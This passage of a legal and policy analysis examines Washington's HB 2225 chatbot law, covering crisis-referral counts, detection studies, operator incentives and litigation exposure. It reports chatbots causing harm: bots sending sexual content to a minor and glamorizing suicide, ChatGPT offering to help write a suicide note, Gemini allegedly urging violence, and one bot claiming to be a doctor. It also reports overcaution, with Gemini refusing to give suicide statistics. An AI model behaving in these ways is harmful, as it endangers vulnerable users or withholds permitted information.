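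An operator can then use the same count for each state. Washington's 2026 number is due first, on January 1, 2027. California's reporting begins on July 1 of that year, and Oregon's first report is due by December 31. That report has to cover referrals made in 2026 "under" a provision that was not yet in force, so an operator could argue that the correct number is zero. Publishing the actual 2026 total with a note about the provision's effective date would be more informative.

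A log like this is itself sensitive. Hanson warns that a company's conclusions about a user's mental state can count as protected health data under a Washington privacy law, the My Health My Data Act. The log does not need to include the text of anyone's messages, and the company can keep it separate from advertising and account profiles and let only a few employees see it. But deleting everything after publishing the number would go too far, because the company may have to show how it reached the total. In some serious cases involving children, Adam's Law will also require it to keep the conversations themselves for at least three years.

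## Judging a disclosure and acting on a bad one

A crisis referral count measures how often an operator's system pointed someone to crisis help, not how many users were in danger. The count can be high because many users were at risk, but also because the detector is very sensitive or a banner keeps reappearing. If the count is low, most users may have been safe, or the system may have missed the ones who weren't.

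A single product setting can greatly change the total. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, after a user sees Claude's crisis banner, it won't appear to them again for about two hours. An app without that setting could show twenty banners in that time.

### The missing figures

Four other figures would help readers interpret the count, and the Act does not require operators to publish any of them:

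- the number of active users
- missed cases, where a user expressed suicidal thoughts and got no referral
- false alarms, where the system referred someone who showed no sign of risk
- what users did after a referral

An operator should already know the first, and can estimate the next two by having people check a sample of conversations. The last is the hardest to find out, because an app can record that a user tapped a hotline link but not that the user called from another phone. Many users will not call at all. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, reports that some people avoid helplines because they fear involuntary hospitalization. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* adds that some users would rather keep talking to the AI than to a person.

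Gluck's chart shows that Oregon's law requires a protocol to provide further intervention if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. Washington's law has no such requirement, so an operator's page may describe only the first referral to a hotline.

### Two services with the same count

Suppose two services each publish a count of 3,000, and each issues at most one referral per conversation.

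| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Conversations that called for a referral | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Conversations that called for one and got it | 2,700 (27%) | 1,900 (95%) |
| Missed cases | 7,300 | 100 |
| False alarms | 300 | 1,100 |
| Published count | 3,000 | 3,000 |

Conversations that called for a referral were only twice as common on Service B as on Service A, but dividing referrals by the number of users makes Service B look ten times as dangerous, with 30 referrals per 1,000 users against 3. Service A also failed to give a referral in 7,300 conversations that called for one. A reader who knew the number of users but not the detection rates would probably choose the wrong service.

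Most of the messages in a count can be false alarms even when the detector is good, because messages about suicide are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages, or 500 in a million, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. In a million messages, a detector that catches 90% of those 500 and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others will flag 450 correctly and about 1,000 wrongly.

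If engineers then halve the rate of false alarms, the total falls from about 1,450 to about 950. The system still correctly flags the same 450 messages, but someone comparing the two years would see a drop of about a third and might conclude that users were doing better.

### A rough check on a published number

The same OpenAI post estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February. If the October rate still held, about 1.35 million people a week would have such conversations.

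At the same rate, a chatbot with 50,000 weekly users would have 75 users at risk each week. Some of them will be the same people from week to week, so the yearly total would be less than 52 times 75, or 3,900. It would still be at least 75, even if the same users were at risk every week, so a published yearly count of 10 would be worth questioning.

A low count would not prove that anything was wrong. ChatGPT's users may differ from those of a companion app, and OpenAI warns that its estimates could change materially as its methods improve. But OpenAI's 0.15% figure covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A Washington protocol must also look for self-harm and eating disorders, so an operator with similar users should expect a higher rate.

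### How well chatbots detect risk and refer users

The most useful evidence on missed cases comes from *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), an audit of real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, employs four of the paper's six authors. An AI model searched 20,000 conversations for signs of suicide or self-harm risk. Clinical psychologists then read conversations that this model had flagged but Ash's own safety classifier had not.

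The psychologists confirmed that the classifier had missed 80 conversations involving risk. In 77 of them, Ash gave crisis resources in its own reply. The other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm, which Ash recognized but the classifier did not. If Slingshot counted only banners, it would leave out all 77 referrals. The number of missed cases could be higher, because nobody reviewed the conversations that neither system flagged. Still, the audit shows that an operator can estimate how many cases its detector misses.

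In tests, general assistants respond much better to plain statements of risk than to risk that emerges slowly. In Anthropic's own tests, its late-2025 models responded appropriately to at least 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk. In longer conversations, the rate was 86% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 78% for Sonnet 4.5, up from 56% for an earlier model. Newer models have probably improved further. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short safety notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. The company reported that its May 2026 updates improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm.

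A referral can also accompany a harmful answer. The nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of AI models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that Transluce found leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were still too willing to help with requests such as farewell notes, sometimes while telling the user to seek support. If such a reply names a hotline, the operator counts it as a referral.

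Good results for general assistants may not apply to companion apps, which the Act covers most clearly. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds under the same conditions and found an average of 15.1 warning signs per trial in the companion apps, compared with 5.0 in the general models. The companion apps glorified or normalized suicide and gave harmful instructions much more often once the simulated user had moved from suicidal thoughts to planning.

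A chatbot that encourages users to seek help might still produce a low count, because encouragement that names no crisis service would probably not be counted. In a 2025 comparison of six models, Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* found that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT encouraged users to seek help in every response. They gave a specific resource, such as a hotline number, much less often, and Grok 3 never gave one.

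Two recent reviews found problems with how chatbots handle less obvious suicide risk and younger users. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* covers eleven studies and concludes that chatbots agreed reasonably well with experts about very high and very low risk, but could not reliably distinguish the levels in between. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that most chatbots now offer crisis resources when a simulated teenager discloses suicidal thoughts. It also describes a test in which researchers posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm and received harmful content 44% of the time.

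Chatbots are also sometimes too cautious. In a 2025 RAND study that Saltz and Leibowicz describe, Gemini refused to give the number of Americans who die by suicide each year, while ChatGPT and Claude answered some questions about which suicide methods are most lethal.

Experts do not always agree on the right response either. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Saltz and Leibowicz found that the field has no shared definitions or benchmarks, so different companies' published detection rates may not be comparable.

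### Incentives to raise or lower the number

Publicity and liability give operators opposite incentives. A company worried about bad publicity has a reason to keep its referral count low. It can make the detector less sensitive, wait longer to show the banner, or train the chatbot to suggest "talking to someone" without naming a service. Each of these changes gives users fewer referrals, and a reader cannot detect any of them from the total.

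The threat of a lawsuit encourages operators to make more referrals. An operator that fails to refer a suicidal user may have violated Section 5, while the Act has no penalty for showing a hotline number to someone who didn't need it. Anthropic openly prefers the second mistake, which makes sense for any single message. But users who see a banner after every sad remark may learn to ignore it. Saltz and Leibowicz also warn that cutting off a conversation and displaying a crisis number may not be adequate support. An operator could publish a high referral count even if it did nothing more than this for each user.

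Liability will probably matter more than disclosure to a company that families are already suing over suicides, while the operator of a small app may care more about how its disclosed count compares with a rival's. The Act is not yet in force, so there are no operator counts to settle the question.

### Signs of a deficient disclosure

Some failures are visible to anyone with a phone, while others only justify a closer look.

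| What a reader finds | What to check | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The disclosure is on the website but not in the app | Every menu, and the web version of the app | The text is there but hard to find |
| In March 2028, the page still gives the number for 2026 | Archived copies and other pages on the site | Hard to think of one, since the 2027 number was due in January |
| The count halves in a year | Changes in users, detector and counting method | A better detector with fewer false alarms |
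| A large service reports zero | Whether its chatbot gives hotline numbers in its own words | The service launched after the year it reports |
| The page describes a banner that does not appear | Repeated tests with plain statements of suicidal intent | The app had shown one recently and was hiding the next |

A change in counting method is the easiest problem to miss, because the new number may be accurate. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. If an operator's page has no such warning, readers can compare its description of the method with the previous year's.

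It is harder to tell from outside whether an operator follows the protocol it publishes. Researchers can test the chatbot, as Common Sense Media (2026) did with Claude, using accounts that represented teenagers. It found that Claude showed crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm, and kept doing so when they pushed back or changed the subject. A single failed test proves little, since the Act requires only "reasonable methods" of detection. If ten plain statements of suicidal intent produce no referral, the evidence against the operator is much stronger.

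Testing a chatbot for a lawsuit may not be "for personal use", so an investigator who does it may not be a "user" under the Act. If so, the chatbot's failure to refer the investigator is not itself a violation, but it is still evidence of how the system responds to real users.

An accurate description of one safeguard can also distract from the lack of others. Character.AI told Futurism that it had added a pop-up directing users to a suicide hotline if they typed certain phrases. Futurism's reporters then found many chatbots devoted to suicide, some of which glamorized it. One of these chatbots had logged more than a million conversations. The protocol that Washington requires must also include measures against content that encourages self-harm, so a pop-up alone would not be enough.

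Anyone who finds a problem should save dated screenshots of both the website and the app. Web archives may keep old copies of a public page, but they usually cannot capture screens inside an app.

### Who can act on a bad disclosure

The Attorney General is in the best position to act, because the state does not have to prove that the disclosure cost anyone money. A missing disclosure page should be one of the simplest violations to prove. Proving that a reported number is wrong takes more work because the evidence is in the company's records. Besides the referral log, the state could demand the query that produced the total, records of any changes to the detector's sensitivity, internal checks for missed cases, and drafts with a different number.

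Section 5(3) requires operators to publish "the number" of notifications, so publishing a false number violates it, just as publishing none does. A false number could also be an ordinary deceptive act under the CPA. Neither theory requires proof that the company meant to deceive, so an honest mistake can be a violation. But an operator that explained its method and promptly corrected an error seems unlikely to be sued.

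A private plaintiff has to connect the bad disclosure to an economic loss, but few people read a safety page before downloading a chatbot. Suppose a mother compares two apps and pays $120 for one because its page promises that the system checks every message, but the company switched the checks off months earlier. She has a good claim because she relied on a specific false statement.

A missing disclosure page is harder to link to a purchase, especially if the subscriber never looked for one. Someone who chose an app because it reported a falsely low count has a better argument, but would still need to show an economic loss under *Montes*.

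### The protocol as evidence in other cases

The published protocol may be more useful in a negligence case after a suicide than in a claim about the disclosure itself. Washington's evidence rules generally allow a plaintiff to use a company's own statements against it, so the hearsay rule should not keep the protocol out. The plaintiff must still show what the published protocol contained when the harm occurred.

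A published count can help prove what the operator knew. A company that reported 3,000 referrals last year will struggle to argue that it could not foresee suicidal users, and the Washington Supreme Court left foreseeability to juries in the lawsuits over poison sold on Amazon. The count does not show that the company knew about the particular user who died, so the plaintiff will also need that user's chat logs. Plaintiffs could use OpenAI's public estimates to make the same argument against the company. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a court had coordinated multiple mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one California proceeding.

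The page can also show what the operator promised. If the page describes a banner for every flagged message, and the logs record twelve flagged messages and no banner, the plaintiff can argue that the operator failed to meet its own standard. In *Joyce v. Department of Corrections* (2005), the Washington Supreme Court accepted that a defendant's internal policies can be evidence of what reasonable care required. Violating those policies does not automatically prove negligence.

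If an operator strengthens its protocol after a death, the rules of evidence generally bar the plaintiff from using that change to prove negligence. The plaintiff may still use it to show that the safeguard was feasible, if the operator disputes that.

A vague page may itself violate Section 5(3), so operators take a risk if they write vaguely for fear of being quoted in court. An honest page can also help the operator's defence. If the operator discloses that the system can miss indirect statements, and the logs show that the system otherwise worked as described, the operator has good evidence that it took care and did not overstate its safeguards.

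### The case for publishing counts anyway

The strongest objection to a public count is that it could make people less safe. Parents might choose the app with the lower number, but that app might be missing more suicidal users. This could well happen if companies publish only totals.

Without the disclosure requirement, outsiders would often have no figure to question. A report of zero referrals from a service with a million users is suspicious, and it gives a journalist or the Attorney General a reason to ask how the service refers people. A company also has to record its referrals to produce a number it can defend, and investigators can check those records later. If the company uses the same method each year, a sudden change in the total can reveal a broken detector, although the total can't show how many people were at risk.

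Voluntary disclosure is a weak substitute for required disclosure. OpenAI's estimates are informative, but OpenAI chose what to measure and can stop publishing them. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concludes that AI companies have not shown enough commitment to voluntarily confirming safety, and that independent researchers need more information from them.

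Legislators could ask for better figures. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*, an analysis of a 2025 draft of that state's law, describes a requirement for regular outside audits with a public summary, and auditors could look for missed cases. The same committee's *AB 1988* (2026) analyses a bill that, as introduced, would pause a chatbot if, twice within 72 hours, a user expressed an intent to harm themselves or others. A person would have to review the conversation before the chatbot could continue, and the operator would report on these pauses each year.

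Even without a new law, Washington operators can publish their number of active users beside the referral count, have clinicians check a sample of conversations each year, and report how many cases the system missed.

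## Estimating the litigation exposure from January 2027

An operator can estimate its exposure under HB 2225 in five steps, by working out how many people in Washington use its chatbot, which duties it is likely to break, how much money those breaches would cost users, which claims would survive its defences, and whether it could pay what it owed. For private suits, the third step, estimating users' financial losses, usually reduces the estimate most.

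### Users and money in Washington

Lawsuits and a bankruptcy have made some of Character.AI's figures public, and these give a sense of scale. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports, citing a court filing by state attorneys general, that users had created more than 21.6 million US accounts by March 2025, more than 2.1 million of them with a declared age under 18. Washington has about 2.3% of the US population, so its proportional share would be roughly 500,000 accounts, including about 48,000 declared as minors'. Many accounts will be duplicates or abandoned, so the number of active users is lower.

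Far fewer people pay. Sacra's *Character.AI*, a company profile, estimates that the business was earning $30 million a year in July 2025, mainly from a $9.99-a-month subscription. Even if all that money had come from American subscribers, Washington's share would be about $690,000 a year from fewer than 6,000 people. If a violation made the service worth 10% less than its price, those subscribers would lose about $69,000 a year in total. Few lawyers would start a class action over that sum, even with trebled damages and a fee award. The earlier example of 50,000 Washington subscribers fits a general assistant much better than a companion app.

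Children's in-app purchases could add to these losses, but each family would have to prove its own. Small losses would not limit the exposure from an Attorney General's case in the same way, because civil penalties do not depend on what users paid.

### Two earlier laws enforced through the CPA

Two other Washington laws rely on the CPA much as HB 2225 does, and they have led to very different amounts of litigation.

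The My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, protects health information that federal medical privacy rules don't cover. Pinto and Nalaschi point out that HB 2225's enforcement clause mirrors the one in that law. Neither law sets fixed damages, but the right to sue under the health data law is otherwise broad. According to Orrick's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington's My Health My Data Act* (2025), it extends to any Washington resident and to other people whose health data a company collects in the state.

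Cassaundra Maxwell filed the first private suit in February 2025, against Amazon, on behalf of a proposed class. She alleged that Amazon had collected biometric data and precise locations that could show when someone was seeking health care. Amazon denied this and told News From The States that it bars app publishers from sending it such data and discards any it receives by accident.

That month, WilmerHale's article *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington's My Health My Data Act* (2025) said the case could set off a wave of similar suits, "or not", depending on how the court ruled. In March 2026, Pinto and Nalaschi wrote that the many lawsuits people had expected "have yet to materialize". The latest news item on Law360's case page, *Maxwell et al v. Amazon.com Inc*, dates from May 2025, when lawyers were still waiting for a court to interpret the Act. No later ruling in the case appears to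 have settled how the Act's enforcement clause works.

The Commercial Electronic Mail Act, which Kenneth Wright used to sue Lyft over a text message, has had the opposite history. The 1998 law bans false or misleading subject lines in marketing emails, and until 2026 a recipient could claim $500 without proving a loss. In April 2025, the Washington Supreme Court held in *Brown v. Old Navy* that any false or misleading information in a subject line breaks the law, even if the line makes clear that the email is an advertisement. The Old Navy emails allegedly misstated how long sales would last.

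Lawyers quickly took advantage of the ruling. Kelley Drye's *Update on the Wave of CEMA Lawsuits (February 2026)* (2026) counted more than 60 suits. A month later, Mon (2026), in *Washington Amends State Anti-Spam Law*, put the number above 100 and attributed the increase to the $500 award. Morgan Lewis' *Washington Legislature Narrows State Anti-Spam Law After Retail Litigation Surge* (2026) reported nearly 200 class actions by June. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Evergreen Pastures*, write that Washington has replaced California as the favourite state of plaintiffs' lawyers.

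The legislature then cut the award to $100 and required plaintiffs to show that the sender knew, or should have realized, that the subject line was misleading. The governor signed that amendment on March 23, 2026, one day before signing HB 2225. The amendment took effect on June 11 and does not apply to suits already filed. The number of suits nearly doubled between late March and late June, which suggests that some lawyers hurried to file under the old rules, although the two counts come from different law firms.

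Fixed damages make a class action worth bringing even if nobody lost much. Morgan Lewis gives the example of a single email to half a million Washington residents, which could lead to claims of $50 million even at the reduced rate of $100 per recipient. By contrast, if a chatbot operator failed to show half a million users a required notice, their private claims under HB 2225 would be worth nothing unless the missing notice cost them money.

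Fixed damages are not the only factor behind these lawsuits. The email law had offered $500 for decades before *Brown* but was largely unused for most of that time. Lawyers also needed a ruling that made violations easy to prove. Access to evidence matters too. Anyone with an old email can check whether a "last day" sale continued, but a phone's owner usually can't see what an app sends to Amazon. Chatbot users are more like email recipients because they can often save the conversation.

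California's SB 243 will eventually provide a better comparison. Plaintiffs have been able to recover at least $1,000 per violation under it since January 2026, but no widely reported private suit appears to have relied on it in its first eleven months. Families with serious injuries may prefer negligence claims, which can be worth much more than $1,000.

Email plaintiffs in federal court must also show a concrete injury, regardless of what the state statute offers. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Washington's Courts and Legislature Are Pushing Back* describes a December 2025 ruling, *Montes v. Catalyst Brands*, that an email plaintiff had not shown one. (This is a separate case from the Washington Supreme Court's decision about leggings.) Other federal judges in the state have paused email suits until the Ninth Circuit decides the appeal. The outcome should matter less for HB 2225, because a plaintiff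 who can prove a loss of money under the CPA will normally have a concrete injury.

### The lawsuits already filed

NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) counted at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harm from chatbots by September 2026, many of them involving children. These cases show which breaches are likely to matter most under the new law.

Juliana Montoya, from Colorado, was 13 when she began using Character.AI's chatbots. According to her family, the chatbots introduced sexual content that she had not asked for and at first tried to stop. She later confided in another chatbot about severe mental health problems, and died by suicide in November 2023. Her family was among those that settled with the company in January 2026.

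The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, are still suing OpenAI over his death in 2025. ChatGPT had offered to help write his suicide note. In March 2026, the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, sued Google. They allege that its Gemini chatbot encouraged him to commit mass violence before he died by suicide. Google replied that AI models are not perfect and that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline.

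States have also begun to sue. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI and its founders on January 8, 2026. Pennsylvania took action in May over a Character.AI character that allegedly claimed to be a licensed doctor. Bernard and Hendrix describe eight state complaints filed against OpenAI that October, which allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not.

All of this conduct happened before 2027, so HB 2225 would not apply to it. The table covers hypothetical similar events in Washington after the law takes effect.

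| Case | What HB 2225 would add | How much it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Montoya family against Character.AI | A breach of the rule on sexual content with minors, and perhaps of the protocol rule | Useful evidence of negligence, if the company knew her age or directed the chatbot to minors |
| Raine family against OpenAI | A possible breach of the rule on content that encourages self-harm | Useful evidence of negligence, if ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot |
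| Gavalas family against Google | Little, if Gemini did refer him to a hotline | Slight, because the manipulation rules do not protect adults |
| Kentucky against Character.AI | Specific duties whose violation is automatically unfair or deceptive | A great deal, because the state need not prove an economic loss |
| Eight states against OpenAI | The same | A great deal, if ChatGPT is covered |

The CPA would not compensate the families for a death, so they would still rely mainly on negligence. In *Scott*, the case about poison sold through Amazon, the privacy group EPIC argued that Amazon's extensive tracking of customers contradicted its claim that it could not identify vulnerable buyers (EPIC, *Washington Supreme Court Allows "Suicide Kit" Lawsuit Against Amazon to Proceed*, 2026). The same argument would apply to a chatbot company that stores its users' conversations.

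The state cases would gain more, because Washington could simply show that the company had no working protocol. Even the Pennsylvania allegation might fit Section 3, since a chatbot that claims to be a licensed doctor also implies that it is human.

### Whether a judgment can be collected

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, nine months after settling with the families. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing that blamed high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The company could no longer generate enough cash to continue in its existing form. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) emphasizes the size of its losses. The lawsuits contributed to the company's failure, but it might have failed without them.

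Bankruptcy automatically stops most private lawsuits against a company. A state can usually continue a case that enforces its consumer laws, but it can't collect a money judgment outside the bankruptcy. Ordinary plaintiffs have to file claims and share whatever remains after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid. Character.AI's list of creditors and other interested parties has more than 200 names.

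The sale limits them further. A court notice in the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes a proposed sale of its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". A buyer on those terms generally gets the app without the old company's debts, so people with claims must seek payment from the sale proceeds.

Character.ai's bankruptcy sale may not raise much money to pay legal claims. On December 2, the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for its app, brand and AI models. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the bid at over $32 million, and The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. Disney separately agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to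 some of the technology and for certain legal claims. Together the bids total about $52 million, compared with the $193 million that Sacra says the company had raised from investors. The court scheduled a hearing on the sales for December 7 and 8.

These sums are small compared with the penalties HB 2225 allows. If Washington could have applied the Act to Character.AI's past conduct, and a judge had imposed $666 for each of the roughly 48,000 accounts declared as belonging to minors, the total would have been about $32 million. That is as much as the winning bidder offered for the whole platform.

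Washington's Attorney General, Nick Brown, took part in Character.AI's bankruptcy without suing the company. He and a bipartisan group of states filed a notice about harm to children and the handling of users' private information, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General's *AG Brown seeks consumer protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) puts the group at 40 attorneys general. They wanted any buyer to check ages by more than a self-declared birthday, limit minors' open-ended chats, and keep crisis safeguards. The notice warned the court and bidders about these concerns and reserved the states' right to object, but did not ask for money.

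The events behind that notice show the risk of relying on slow state investigations. Several states began investigating Character.AI after a wrongful death suit in 2024 and tried to negotiate safety terms with the company. When it filed for bankruptcy, they had not reached an agreement, and only Kentucky had sued.

In November, 42 attorneys general challenged the sale because its terms did not require the buyer to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour requests to delete data (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats*, 2026). Washington's was among them (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, 2026). Oregon's justice department announced that the states had also obtained a court-appointed monitor to review the sale of user data (Nguyen, *Keeping Kids Safe*, 2026). The company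 now says the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. State lawyers can therefore influence what happens to an insolvent operator's users, even if they never collect a penalty from it.

The company expects the sale to close on about December 31, one day before HB 2225 takes effect. If the sale closes on time, the new owner will be the operator from the Act's first day. It would be liable for its own violations even if the sale were free of old claims. It will need the old company's records to publish a count of crisis referrals for 2026. The attorneys general believe that Character.AI probably classified many minors as adults, so the new owner may also have more minors among its users than it expects.

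A future plaintiff may have trouble collecting from the new owner too. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the buyer was incorporated on November 13, the day before Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder for the app. The judge made Character.AI reveal the buyer's backer, an investment firm called Octave Advisors. A newly formed company may own little besides the app it runs, and investors usually don't have to pay its debts.

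Plaintiffs should find out early whether an operator has insurance and whether anyone else is liable. Google joined the January settlements with the families, and Kentucky named Character.AI's founders as defendants. HB 2225 places duties only on operators, so negligence and product liability claims may reach more defendants who can pay.

### Three operators compared

The user numbers in this table are invented. The retailer's bot is free, and greets returning customers by name.

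| | Small companion app | Large general assistant | Retailer's service bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the Act | Yes | More likely than not | Only if it sustains a relationship and is likely to elicit emotional responses |
| Washington users | 20,000 | 1.5 million | 200,000 |
| Subscribers and yearly fee | 1,000 at $120 | 100,000 at $240 | None |
| Likeliest breach | Weak protocol, no published count, or romance with minors | Missed notices, or safeguards that fail in long chats | No notices or protocol, because the retailer thought it was exempt |
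| Provable loss | Fees and children's purchases | Fees, if users can link them to a breach | Rarely any |
| Best defence | No economic loss | Arbitration and a class waiver | The customer-service exclusion |
| Ability to pay | Poor | Good | Good |

The companion app's operator is the most likely to break the law and the least able to pay a judgment. A plaintiff's lawyer would rather sue the assistant's operator, which has a hundred times as many subscribers, but the assistant's terms probably prevent a class action. The retailer faces little risk from private suits. IAPP predicts that every company will soon talk to its customers through a chatbot. If so, businesses like this retailer could become the largest group of operators unaware that the law covers them.

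### Low, middle and high cases

The three cases below estimate what each operator would pay others for its conduct in 2027. They exclude the operator's own legal costs and all claims for death or injury. The terms of Character.AI's settlements with the families are not public, so they can't be used to estimate what such a claim is worth.

In the low case, nobody brings a class action and the state does not sue. One subscriber in a thousand complains and gets a year's fee back.

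In the middle case, the courts enforce the class waivers. One subscriber in a thousand brings an individual claim, and the operator settles each claim for $10,000, most of which covers legal and arbitration fees. The Attorney General also investigates the app and the assistant, and the operator of each settles for a tenth of the product's yearly subscription revenue in Washington. The retailer settles with one customer, and the state takes no action against it.

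In the high case, the class waivers fail. Subscribers prove that the violation made the service worth 10% less than its price, and the judge trebles their damages. Their lawyers receive $200,000 from the app and $2 million from the assistant. The state also wins against all three operators by proving that violations affected a tenth of their users. The judge counts one violation per affected user and imposes a $666 penalty for each.

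| Operator | Low | Middle | High | State's share of the high case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small companion app | $120 | $22,000 | $1.57 million | 85% |
| Large general assistant | $24,000 | $3.4 million | $109.1 million | 92% |
| Retailer's service bot | $0 | $10,000 | $13.3 million | 100% |

The high case is mostly a guess about how a judge would count violations. The assistant's penalty alone would be $1.125 billion if the judge counted 150,000 violations at the maximum of $7,500 each, but $7,500 if the judge treated the whole failure as a single violation.

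The company behind the app could not easily pay $1.57 million. If Washington provides 2.3% of the app's American revenue, the company earns about $5.2 million a year from it nationwide and may spend more than that on computing. It would probably negotiate a much smaller payment or file for bankruptcy. The assistant's owner could pay $109.1 million but would have good reason to appeal first.

For most operators, the low case seems the most likely in 2027, with a probability of perhaps 80%. A well-known company whose chatbot has already been linked to a child's death should plan for the middle case. The high case requires the plaintiffs and the state to win almost every disputed point, so its probability for any one operator is probably well below 5%. An operator that ignores the protocol or the manipulation rules would face a much larger risk.

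### Predictions of heavy litigation

Morgan Lewis predicted in April 2026 that the private rights of action in Washington and Oregon would significantly increase litigation risk for companies with interactive AI. Oregon's law is the more serious risk because it provides fixed damages. A lawyer who could represent an app's users in either state would normally start with those in Oregon.

There are still good reasons to expect some suits in Washington. The state now has many lawyers with recent experience of consumer class actions, and the amended email law has made email cases there less profitable. Missing notices are also easy to document. However, Frankfurt Kurnit reports that firms are responding to the amendment by bringing email claims in other states, such as California, Florida, Indiana and Maryland, which suggests that they prefer familiar claims elsewhere to new kinds of claims in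 Washington.

HB 2225 will probably appear most often as an extra claim in suits over deaths and serious injuries. Adding the claim takes a family's lawyer little work and may bring an award of attorney's fees if the child also spent money. Counting every complaint that mentions the Act would overstate its effect, because many of those families would have sued anyway.

The health data law seems the closest guide to how many suits will depend on HB 2225 itself. Chatbot plaintiffs have some advantages over Maxwell, including subscription receipts and chat logs, so a few more cases are likely. A reasonable forecast is fewer than ten in 2027. One successful case by the Attorney General could cost operators more than all of those private suits combined.

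That forecast could become outdated quickly. The email law drew few lawsuits for most of three decades, until one ruling made its claims easy to win. The same could happen with HB 2225 if a court decides that subscribers can recover their fees whenever an operator lacked a lawful protocol. The legislature could also add fixed damages, although many of its members think they haven't done enough to limit suits under the email law and plan to revisit that law next session.
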